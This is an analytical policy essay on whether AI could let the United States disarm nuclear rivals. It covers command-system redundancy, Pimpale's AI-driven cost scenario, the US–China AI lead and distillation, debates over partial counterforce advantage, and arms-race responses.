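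Command systems look like a weak point because even a state with hundreds of launchers relies on a few people to authorise their use, and those people depend on a limited number of sensors, command posts and communication links. The system also has to work quickly, because orders may have to go out before the attacker's missiles land. AI might help an intelligence service understand how a rival's network fits together, or find faults in its software. It could help the network's owner at least as much, because the owner can examine the whole network at leisure and repair any faults it finds.

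Nuclear states have expected attacks on their command systems for decades and have built several separate ways to send an order, all of which an attacker must block. If a rival had five independent channels and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five would be only 59 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would require about a 99 per cent chance against each. Shared equipment would make the channels easier to block together, so redundancy helps most when they use different technology.

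Some states have also arranged for retaliation without a fresh order. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. Pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons, has a similar effect, though it carries its own dangers. Cutting communications with forces that have such arrangements might delay retaliation without preventing it. China is probably more exposed, because it has kept tight central control and its crews need orders both to fit stored warheads to missiles and to fire them. Chinese leaders could reduce that exposure by sending out warheads and instructions early in a crisis.

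Delay could help an attacker against launchers, as Winter-Levy suggested, but it would help much less against a submarine that the attacker could not find and whose crew could wait days to hear from its commanders.

An attacker also could not know in advance whether the attempt would work. Winter-Levy's point that nobody can rehearse on a rival's real network applies here, and a routine equipment change could remove a weakness without the attacker knowing. The rival may also have undiscovered back-up channels. AI might improve the estimate of the chance of success, but it could not supply evidence that nobody had collected.

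The result would also be close to all or nothing. Suppose that 100 of a rival's warheads survive a strike and the attacker believes it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing any of them from being launched. The average number launched would be five, which missile defences might handle, but in practice the rival would launch either none or all 100. If it launched all 100, a one in twenty chance, the 44 American interceptors would stop about 24.

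## Would long-term investment give the United States a large and lasting lead?

None of the three technical routes would let the United States disarm China or Russia today, but a government that invests for ten or twenty years is betting on later technology. People who favour such investment make two arguments. The more modest one is that AI will improve the sensors, planning systems and interceptors that the United States already has. Software would sort satellite images faster, pick fainter sounds out of sonar data and waste fewer interceptors. These gains are likely, but factors that software does not change, such as a missile's flight time, would soon limit them.

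Many of the systems a disarming strike would need are physically possible but far too expensive. The ambitious argument is that the United States could afford them if AI took over most of the research and design.

### Pimpale's scenario

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think-tank. Most of the numbers come from his longer essay on AI and counterforce.

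Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038. AI has kept improving at about its recent pace, and either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. The best systems write most software, do most routine office work and run around the clock, though they need not be superintelligent. Both countries have built them into their defence industries. Russia has little AI industry of its own, so Pimpale treats it mainly as a possible target.

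The leading country would use AI for programming, electronics, mechanical design, basic research and project management. One engineer could then do the work of many, handling tasks such as running experiments and meeting people in person while AI did the rest. Pimpale expects this to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford large fleets of surveillance satellites and underwater drones, as well as a missile defence made up of cheap ground-based interceptors, about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and lasers to help tell warheads from decoys. Pimpale thinks such a defence could stop a few dozen missiles that survived a strike, though probably not an intact arsenal.

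Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough AI lead would need two to five years to build all this. A rival would see the interceptors going into orbit and start to respond. He expects the leader to stay ahead anyway, because its better AI would let it improve its systems faster than the rival could counter them.

### Evidence and assumptions

The steps in this argument have very different support.

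| Step | Pimpale's estimate | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most programming | Multi-day tasks by the early 2030s | Good evidence. Programmers already use AI heavily, and the forecast now looks cautious |
| AI designs electronics and hardware | Most design work by the mid-2030s | Extrapolation from software. He calls mechanical design "more speculative" |
| Military hardware gets cheaper | Tenfold | Two launch companies' accounts, and a study that ranks industries by exposure to AI |
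| Launches get cheaper | From $1,600 to $100 per kilogram | An assumption that SpaceX can reuse its Starship rocket routinely |
| Orbital interceptors get cheaper | From about $1 million to $100,000 each | His own guess, starting from a 1988 estimate |
| Factories build them quickly | Three to five years | An assumption, which he lists among the largest uncertainties |
| The rival cannot keep up | For the whole two to five years | An assumption about the size of the AI lead |

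The cost of the orbital layer depends on the estimates for launching and building the interceptors. Pimpale assumes that each interceptor weighs a tonne, so launching 100,000 of them at $100 per kilogram would cost $10 billion. Building them at $100,000 each would cost another $10 billion. At today's launch price, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. His total is $200,000 per interceptor in orbit, less than a hundredth of the $22 million per satellite that the Congressional Budget Office assumed. Even a tenfold saving on the CBO's figure would not close the gap.

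Pimpale's illustration of the cost exchange has a similar problem. He imagines that stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, and says that building interceptors would become rational if they cost $100,000, a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the defender would still need several interceptors for each warhead.

### What AI leaves expensive

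Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole process gains when only part of it improves:

overall improvement = 1 ÷ (share unaffected + share affected ÷ improvement in that share)

If AI made 70 per cent of a project ten times cheaper and left the cost of the rest unchanged, the whole project would be about 2.7 times cheaper. If AI made that 70 per cent free, the project would be about 3.3 times cheaper. Even if AI's share were free, it would have to be 90 per cent of the project to make the whole ten times cheaper.

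Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but says that each one sits in a silo costing $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. The combined cost would therefore fall from $91 million to about $24 million, a little less than fourfold. Grouping interceptors would spread the cost of construction, as he suggests. Some of the saving on the interceptor would not come from AI, since he thinks a company like SpaceX could already build one for about a quarter of the present price.

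The company accounts lead to a similar result. Pimpale uses filings from Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which build and launch small rockets. One spends 48 per cent of its budget on research and development and 31 per cent on production, and the other spends 28 per cent and 51 per cent. Overheads such as finance and legal work take up the remaining fifth. If AI made all the research and overheads free, the first company's costs would fall to about a third and the second's to about half. To reach a tenfold saving, the first would also have to cut its production costs by about 70 per cent and the second by about 80 per cent.

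He argues that production costs also include a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for research and for testing each design, which is a good reason to expect AI to make some components much cheaper. But star trackers are expensive largely because suppliers sell so few, and an order for 100,000 would spread the research cost over many more units with or without AI. China could get the same saving by ordering in bulk.

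### Factories, tests and organisations

Amdahl's law applies to time as well as money. Suppose a new interceptor takes ten years, four for design and software and six for building factories, flight-testing, production and training crews. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the programme would still take 6.4 years. Cutting that to Pimpale's two to five years would require speeding up the other work too. Better simulations might reduce the number of flight tests, and a government could build factories before testing was complete, but it would risk producing thousands of faulty interceptors.

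Pimpale accepts much of this. He writes that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up research, because people could not run experiments fast enough to supply it with results. He also says that building hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors takes know-how that factory workers learn on the job and AI may be unable to provide.

The political scientist James Fearon extends this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND, a US research organisation, and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person, has produced a brilliant idea for a drone swarm. Companies would still have to build the factories, and the armed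 forces would have to learn to use the weapon. Each stage would involve thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, who often know things that others do not. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country used AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that this would depend more on politics and organisation than on the AI.

Fearon also argues that there are limits to what any AI could predict. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no adversary can know the choice before the order goes out. Launcher crews could choose hiding places the same way. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, as Winter-Levy also pointed out, so Fearon sees no way for AGI to reliably estimate the chance that the strike's thousands of uncertain steps would all work. He draws on the researcher Edward Geist, who argued in 2023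 that combining the sensor data needed for such a strike may be beyond any computer.

This is a strong argument against a president ever being confident of complete success, but a weaker one against partial gains. Fearon accepts that AGI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation if the rival left its forces unchanged, but he thinks the rival would respond with countermeasures.

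RAND researchers have also considered a much faster change. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly give the first country to build it a decisive "wonder weapon" and so a large advantage. He asked senators what the government would do if a company's next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent. Software of that quality could appear suddenly because copying it takes no factory, but a "wonder weapon" made up of satellites or interceptors would have to go through all the stages Fearon describes. Sudden advances are therefore most likely in cyber operations, where AI would also help the defender.

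Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, years before Pimpale's scenario begins. If he is right, the research could start early, but the factories would still take time to build.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Pimpale's scenario depends on one country being far ahead in AI. The research group Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models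 on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the best open models, whose files anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which puts the difference between the top models' scores at 2.7 per cent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. Scores this close can still reflect a lag of several months, since models released a few months apart can score within a few points of each other. The lag in months is more useful here because it can be compared with the time needed to build weapons.

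American companies also hold back some of their best models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

### Why the gap has stayed small

The gap is small considering how much more computing power American companies have. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, which ought to give them a lead of about 13 months. The ratio is about six to one for the two countries' total AI computing capacity, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which puts the American share of the world total at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent.

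The Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies win back about half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, but the American companies' terms forbid rivals to distil their models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, from over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes many papers on distillation by researchers tied to China's armed forces and defence industry.

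American companies are now making distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows distillers collecting 90–99 per cent less data, though the company expects them to find ways round the new safeguards. Resellers in China still sell access through overseas proxies, and customers can still see a model's actions when it writes and tests code for them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts distillation and China's access to rented chips.

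Ideas would spread even without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers also change jobs, and knowing that something is possible helps a competitor.

### Would the lead last long enough?

If China lost all these ways of following American work, ChinaTalk estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind. That is still well short of two years, the least time Pimpale thinks the leader would need to build its systems. The cost advantage he describes also depends on the rival's costs staying the same. With a seven-month lag, Chinese engineers would have AI as good as the Americans started with for the last 17 months of a two-year programme, or for the last ten months with a 14-month lag. They could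 use it to design decoys or faster-burning missiles.

More computing power would not easily stretch the lead to several years. A ratio of 16 to one is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. A 26-month lead would need a ratio of 256 to one. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the gap will stay about the same size. It estimates that Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips and pay around 60 per cent more for the same computing power.

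Pimpale gives two reasons to expect a larger gap. Governments may come to treat AI research as a military secret, which would stop much of the copying. And once AI does a large share of AI research, the country with the better models could improve them faster and extend its lead. The second reason matters more because the relation between computing power and months of lead might no longer hold. AI research consists largely of programming, which is what models do best. So far the gap has not widened much, although American laboratories have been giving AI more of their own work. Distillation may be part of the reason, since it passes some of the gains to China, so the evidence is too weak to rule out a growing lead.

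A lead in AI models would also matter only if it became a lead in weapons. Pimpale thinks that longer timelines favour China, which has the stronger industry for building chips and powering data centres. If factories are the main constraint on his scenario, the United States may be behind in manufacturing, which AI doesn't speed up, even though it is ahead in the work that AI does speed up. He is very uncertain which country will end up ahead.

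American officials have not decided how large a lead they would need. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and that nobody had a clear answer.

### The precedent of multiple warheads

The United States has led in a counterforce technology before. In 1970 it deployed the first missiles with several independently aimed warheads (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs), which considerably improved an attacker's odds. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo uses two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile, but a single missile with ten warheads can attack five silos.

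The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them about the middle of the decade, so the American lead lasted roughly five years. MIRVs then worked better for the Soviet Union than for the United States, which had pioneered them, because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. The 308 heaviest could carry ten each, enough to aim almost three warheads at every one of the roughly 1,050 American ICBM silos. By the end of the decade, many American officials feared that a Soviet strike could destroy their own missiles.

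Some leads have lasted much longer. American submarines stayed quieter than Soviet ones for decades, although Russia's newest may now be nearly as quiet. Quiet submarines depended on experienced shipyards and skilled crews, which a rival could not acquire quickly. The Soviet Union could copy MIRVs faster because it already had the large missiles to carry them. AI models have spread faster than either technology, so a lasting American advantage would probably have to come from the equipment, data and skills that the armed forces build up around them. The US Navy's recordings of other countries' submarines are one example of such data.

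### What the Pentagon is buying

Most of the Pentagon's planned spending on AI and autonomous weapons is for conventional war. Its 2027 budget request totals $1.5 trillion, including $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and delivering supplies under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them, would receive up to $54.6 billion, up from $226 million the year before. Officials compared the plan with the drone war in Ukraine and said the technology was changing within weeks. Most of the group's money depends on a separate spending bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

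In January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy with a similar emphasis. It sets up seven projects, each with one person in charge and a tight schedule. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, lists them as Swarm Forge, Agent Network, Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents. Their work includes drone swarms, software agents that help commanders manage a battle, simulations, and faster ways of turning intelligence into weapons.

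Of the seven projects, Project Grant comes closest to nuclear strategy. Briefly's *DOD's AI acceleration strategy* quotes the project's aim as moving deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That could mean conventional deterrence, nuclear deterrence or both. The published summaries of the projects do not mention finding mobile launchers or submarines.

None of these budget figures lists nuclear missions separately. Golden Dome is the clearest overlap with them, and the Pentagon lists it beside AI and data infrastructure among the president's priorities. Some conventional projects could also help search for nuclear forces, since software that coordinates drones or merges sensor reports can serve either purpose. Chinese planners cannot tell from the budget which purpose the Pentagon intends.

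If Pimpale's estimate were right, 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost less than half of the one-year request for the drone group alone. At the Congressional Budget Office's price, they would cost nearly one and a half times the entire defence request.

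## What could the United States do with a partial advantage?

Investment in AI is more likely to improve American counterforce than to perfect it. Suppose better sensors and planning software let the United States destroy 90 per cent of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that specialists disagree about how useful this would be. Most academics think it would be of little use, because the remaining 10 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still devastate the United States. The US government and a smaller group of academics see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

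A partial advantage could save lives if a nuclear war broke out. It could also give the United States bargaining power, because a president who expected smaller losses might take bigger risks in a crisis. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who oppose trying to limit the damage from a Chinese attack, warn that people often confuse these two benefits. They quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote in 1969 that real leaders would regard a decision that cost them even one city as a catastrophic blunder. A single surviving warhead might therefore deter a president from starting a war. But a president who already believed that a massive attack was coming would care a great deal whether it destroyed ten cities or a hundred.

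### The case for bargaining power

Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University has made the fullest argument that a partial advantage brings bargaining power, in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He accepts that governments are reluctant to attack a country that can retaliate. But nuclear-armed states still get into crises in which each raises the risk of war and hopes that the other will back down. Kroenig compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In simplified form, the risk a government should accept depends on what it would lose:

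greatest risk worth taking ≈ value of the stake ÷ loss in an all-out nuclear war

If a president thought that an all-out war would be 100 times as bad as giving way, it would be worth running a risk of war of up to about 1 per cent to avoid giving way. Halving the expected loss from war would raise that to about 2 per cent. Kroenig thinks this matters most for the United States because of its promises to allies, many of which have nuclear-armed neighbours.

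Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, involving 52 pairs of opponents, and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to get its way. In Green, Long and colleagues (2017), an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*, he adds that no nuclear-armed state has ever used a military threat to force concessions from a state with nuclear superiority.

Green and Long, who also wrote the history of American submarine-hunting, argue in the same exchange that even an uncertain ability to limit damage would help in a conventional war that China was losing. China might fire a few nuclear weapons to make the United States stop, and the two sides might then trade limited strikes. Beijing would be less likely to fire first if it believed that Washington had a reasonable chance of limiting the damage and would therefore be more willing to let the strikes escalate.

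Lieber and Press make a narrower case for counterforce. Replying to Saperstein in 2018, they wrote that it could be "extraordinarily valuable" if an adversary such as North Korea began to threaten or use nuclear weapons during a war. Their argument is mainly about protection, since the attack would aim to destroy weapons before more of them landed.

### How much harm the survivors could do

According to Arms Control Wonk (2018), Robert Jervis argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that superiority gives a country little leverage if it cannot protect its own society. The outcome of disputes would then depend on the balance of nerves between the two sides.

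Glaser and Fetter accept that a less vulnerable country can bargain harder, but they doubt that destroying most of a large arsenal would make the United States much less vulnerable. In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined "assured destruction" of the Soviet Union as killing 20–25 per cent of its people and destroying half its industry. Planners, who counted mainly blast damage, thought that would take 200 one-megaton warheads. According to later estimates that included fire, 40 such warheads could kill 20 per cent of Americans. Glaser and Fetter add that ten 200-kiloton warheads, aimed at the centres of the ten largest US cities, would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of US output.

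The dispute therefore depends on how quickly the harm levels off as more warheads arrive. The table compares two simple assumptions about a Chinese attack with 600 warheads. In the middle column, every warhead adds the same loss. In the last column, the loss is proportional to 1 − e^(−warheads ÷ 10), so the first ten warheads do about 63 per cent of the harm that 600 would do.

| Warheads that arrive, instead of 600 | Increase in the risk worth taking, if every warhead adds the same loss | Increase in the risk worth taking, if losses level off |
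|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 times | almost none |
| 30 | 20 times | 1.05 times |
| 10 | 60 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 600 times | 10 times |

If losses level off, destroying 95 per cent of the arsenal would give a president almost no reason to take a bigger risk. The figures on fire and on the ten largest cities suggest that the last column is closer to the truth for attacks by tens of warheads. But Glaser wrote in 2019 that he knew of no comprehensive public study of whether a large attack would cause a modern economy to collapse, so the shape of the curve is still partly a matter of judgment.

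Kroenig answered that limiting damage matters however destructive a war would be, and that any president would want to save millions of lives. Glaser and Fetter agreed that saving those lives would be valuable, though many of the survivors might face famine and disease. But they objected that the effort could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade and would make nuclear war more likely.

The second objection can be quantified, because the expected loss is the probability of war multiplied by the loss if war happens. A capability that cut the loss by 20 per cent would leave Americans worse off on average if it made war more than 25 per cent more likely. A capability that cut the loss by 90 per cent would leave them better off on average unless it made war at least ten times as likely.

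### What the record of crises can show

Kroenig's critics also dispute his historical evidence. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), a debate about his book, Glaser argued that nuclear weapons had little to do with many of the 20 crises, such as those over the Congo in 1964 and Angola in 1975. The most serious American–Soviet crises, over Berlin and Cuba, happened before MAD was firmly established, so they cannot show whether a larger arsenal helps a state when both sides can destroy each other. The 52 pairs of opponents also amount to fewer than 52 separate tests, because pairs from the same crisis share many causes.

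Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College examined the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, in Kashmir. Pakistan started the conflict, though it probably had material for fewer warheads than India. India kept its forces on its side of the line dividing Kashmir. Pegahi also questioned the comparison with the game of chicken, asking why the driver of the bigger car would be more willing to risk a crash that would kill both drivers. Rachel Whitlark of the Georgia Institute of Technology noted that China took risks in its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, which had a much larger arsenal.

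Kroenig replied that Glaser had conceded that no current US rival, not even Russia, met the conditions for MAD. But Glaser was only pointing out, in a footnote, what followed from Kroenig's own estimate that Russian retaliation would destroy just 12 American cities. Glaser did accept that reducing vulnerability would help against a small arsenal such as North Korea's. Kroenig also pointed out that the United States has for decades built far more weapons than it needs to retaliate, which suggests that its leaders think superiority matters. Whitlark answered that Kroenig had not tested what the leaders believed.

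Acton and Panda do not try to settle whether a country can win a nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 80 years, and there have been few crises in which anyone plausibly might have. They reason that if a country can win a nuclear war, China's build-up is rapidly reducing American power, but if no country can, the build-up does not reduce the power of the American arsenal.

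The war in Ukraine is one example of the limits of nuclear threats. Russia has nuclear weapons and Ukraine has none, yet Ukraine has kept trying to recover territory that Russia annexed, despite Russian nuclear threats, and has seized land inside Russia. Those threats may have lacked credibility because using the weapons would have harmed Russia in other ways, so the case is better evidence of the limits of coercion than of the value of damage limitation.

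### Two recommendations for American forces

*Optimal Deterrence*, Acton's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States should aim its nuclear weapons only at conventional forces and the industries that support them, and should say publicly that it has stopped targeting its rivals' nuclear forces, command systems and leaders. A president who was losing a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states could begin with a small nuclear strike, perhaps on ships or an isolated base, to frighten the rival into compromising, and hold heavier strikes in reserve. That takes far fewer weapons than destroying an arsenal, so the United States would not need to build more when China did.

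Acton thinks damage limitation would fail because crews can hide mobile launchers, rivals can build more weapons, and silo-based missiles may leave before the attacking warheads land. He cites a 2023 study group convened by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that supported counterforce but acknowledged that the United States would probably still suffer death and destruction on a scale its leaders considered unacceptable. The group defended the policy by arguing that saving some lives has moral value. Acton replies that the policy puts more lives at risk by making a large nuclear war more likely.

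In *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, a 2026 paper for the Atlantic Council, Kroenig and Rosenstein argue that the United States should keep counterforce and add to its deployed arsenal. They would put more warheads on existing missiles and develop a nuclear cruise missile for submarines. They argue that authoritarian leaders value their nuclear forces and their hold on power more than the lives of their people, so threatening those forces deters them better. The possibility of an American counterforce strike would also make a rival less sure that it could gain anything from using a few nuclear weapons.

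Acton's answer to the first point is convincing for an all-out war. American strikes on conventional forces and industry would already have killed or doomed hundreds of millions of people, so a surviving nuclear arsenal would have little left to defend. It is less convincing for the early stages of a war, when a rival's leaders would still have a country and an army and might fear losing their missiles.

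Part of Kroenig's case is out of date. In 2017 he recommended that the United States accept that China would always be able to retaliate, but keep a larger arsenal and some ability to limit damage. He and Rosenstein now cite an official commission that expects China to match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s.

### Would a president act on the software's word?

Any use of a partial advantage depends on how much leaders trust their information. Lalwani pointed out that no one could be certain an AI system had found every Chinese weapon without also being certain that it had detected every decoy and disguise. She cited Edward Geist's argument that a defender could use AI to improve its deceptions. Winter-Levy added that a president who believed the system would still have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. He noted that the United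 States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate it.

In peacetime, analysts could use another satellite to check some of the launchers the software reported, but they could not learn from this how many it had missed. To estimate that number, they could compare two independent searches. Suppose one search found 110 launchers, another found 100, and 90 were on both lists. Statisticians would estimate the total as 110 × 100 ÷ 90, or about 122. Together the searches would have found 120, which suggests that they missed only about two.

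The method assumes that each launcher has the same chance of appearing in either search. If China kept 12 of its 132 launchers in tunnels where neither search could detect them, the comparison would still suggest that two were missing. A better algorithm trained on the same kind of images would not correct the error, and the estimate would look just as precise. Chinese crews could also behave differently in a war.

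A partial advantage can tempt a president who is much less than certain, however. Glaser and Fetter describe a president who fears that a rival is about to launch a massive attack. That president must choose between possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering retaliation. Striking first lowers the expected loss if:

chance that the rival is about to attack > loss from its surviving weapons ÷ loss from a full attack

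If losses level off as in the table, and 30 Chinese warheads would get through after an American strike, the president would have to be about 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming for a first strike to make sense. Against a rival with 60 warheads, only one of which would get through, 10 per cent would be enough. If ten more got through because the software had missed them, the president would need to be about two-thirds sure. The calculation also leaves out everyone the American strike would kill and the chance that the crisis would pass. A confident but mistaken count would be most dangerous against a small arsenal, because the president would have most reason to believe that a strike could work.

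Secrecy also makes bargaining harder. Winter-Levy noted that other countries might not notice if the United States began using AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collects. Beijing would not make concessions in response to an advantage it did not know about. If Washington revealed enough to be believed, Chinese crews could change their habits and weaken the advantage. A secret advantage is therefore more useful for protecting the United States in a war than for pressuring China in a crisis.

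### Where the advantage would matter most

The table covers the case in which the current American interceptors face no decoys and would let through about ten of 30 surviving warheads. Glaser and Fetter use ten warheads on ten cities as the lower end of their range for meaningful damage limitation. The last column shows how much of each arsenal a strike would have to destroy to keep retaliation to that level.

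| Rival | Warheads counted | Survivors if a strike destroys 90% | Share to destroy so that about ten arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 6 | 50% |
| China | 601 | 60 | 95% |
| Russia | 1,796 deployed | 180 | 98% |

The figure for North Korea is too pessimistic, because many of its warheads could not reach the United States. The hunt for Iran's launchers suggests that the United States might be able to destroy half of North Korea's, but that hunt took weeks, and North Korea could fire in the meantime. If only six North Korean warheads survived, the United States could aim seven interceptors at each.

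Finding the launchers would still be hard. Acton points out that North Korea has bridges, tunnels and other shelters everywhere. The interceptors that defend the United States also would not protect Seoul or Tokyo, which North Korea could hit with shorter-range missiles, so a strike could spare most American cities and still fail to protect US allies.

The US advantage over China has already shrunk. Glaser and Fetter counted only about 45 Chinese missiles able to reach American cities in 2016, and thought that US forces could then have kept Chinese retaliation below McNamara's threshold. Brookings (2019) judged that China's improvements seemed aimed at making its forces more survivable, and that they worried Washington because they would reduce the US ability to limit damage. If China reaches the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon expects by 2030, a strike would have to destroy 97 per cent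 of them.

The years when the United States had a large nuclear advantage over China offer a rough test of how much bargaining power such an advantage gives. China still built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, although nobody knows what else it might have done without the American advantage. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that Americans would not care enough about such places to risk a nuclear war, so a threat to start one would not be credible. They think AI could still help a country win limited conventional wars, even if every nuclear arsenal stayed intact.

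A long conventional war over Taiwan is the best case for a partial advantage over China. Green and Long expect that the crews of mobile launchers would struggle to stay hidden for weeks, because they would have to refuel, rest and coordinate with support vehicles. AI could help intercept and sort their radio messages. Glaser and Fetter reply that China is rich and technically advanced enough to do whatever it judges necessary to protect its deterrent. Finding a modestly larger share of launchers would save American lives, on average, only if it did not also push Chinese leaders to use nuclear weapons earlier.

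A partial advantage would matter least against Russia. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads would leave about 180, and Russia has long been able to launch its silo-based missiles before an attack lands. Acton and Panda suggest that the United States could keep a counterforce policy toward one great power, probably Russia, and settle for less against a second. But counterforce would protect Americans least against Russia, so this choice would make little sense unless Washington valued the policy mainly as reassurance for European allies.

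The United States would therefore gain the most protection against North Korea, but it could not easily confine its advantage to that country, because the same satellites and software could search for Chinese launchers. Carnegie Endowment's *Proportionate Deterrence* (2021) warned that new capabilities against North Korea's mobile weapons would probably make relations with China less stable. Lieber and Press expect the United States to build such systems for conventional war in any case. Green and Long think that, whatever Washington said, China would see them as an attempt to limit damage in a nuclear war.

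## How do China and Russia respond?

If Washington said a new tracking system was only for conventional war or for use against North Korea, Chinese and Russian planners would have to decide how far to believe it. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Software that merges sensor reports is hard to classify as either, because it could guide strikes on ships in the Taiwan Strait or on nuclear missiles inland. If a rival's response alarms the United States into taking a further step, the two countries are in an action–reaction arms race.

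### How many warheads are enough?

A government that relies on retaliation can estimate the arsenal it needs from the number of warheads it wants to have left after an attack:

warheads needed = survivors wanted ÷ share expected to survive

A state that wants 50 warheads to survive an attack needs 100 if half would survive and 500 if only one in ten would. If it expects missile defences to stop some of the survivors, it needs that many more to survive. The last column of the table assumes that the defences stop 24 warheads, which is roughly what the 44 American interceptors could stop if one were fired at each of 44 warheads with no decoys among them.

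| Share expected to survive | Warheads needed for 50 survivors | Warheads needed if defences also stop 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 148 |
| 25% | 200 | 296 |
| 10% | 500 | 740 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,480 |

The number of warheads a rival needs rises faster as the share it expects to survive a first strike shrinks. A fall in that share from 50 to 25 per cent adds 100 warheads, while a fall from 10 to 5 per cent adds 500. Missile defence also adds more to the requirement when fewer warheads survive. To make up for 24 intercepted warheads, the rival needs 48 extra if half its arsenal survives and 480 if 5 per cent does. Even a small defence can therefore prompt a large build-up by a state that also fears a disarming strike.

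The American capability doesn't have to exist to have this effect. Suppose China wants to have 50 warheads left after an attack. Its planners see an 80 per cent chance that half its arsenal would survive and a 20 per cent chance that an American breakthrough would leave only a tenth. On average 42 per cent would survive, so about 120 warheads would leave 50 on average. But if the breakthrough came, only 12 of the 120 would be left. To be sure of 50 either way, China would need 500, five times the 100 it would need if there were no chance of a breakthrough. It might settle for fewer if its leaders thought that 12 surviving warheads would deter an attack well enough.

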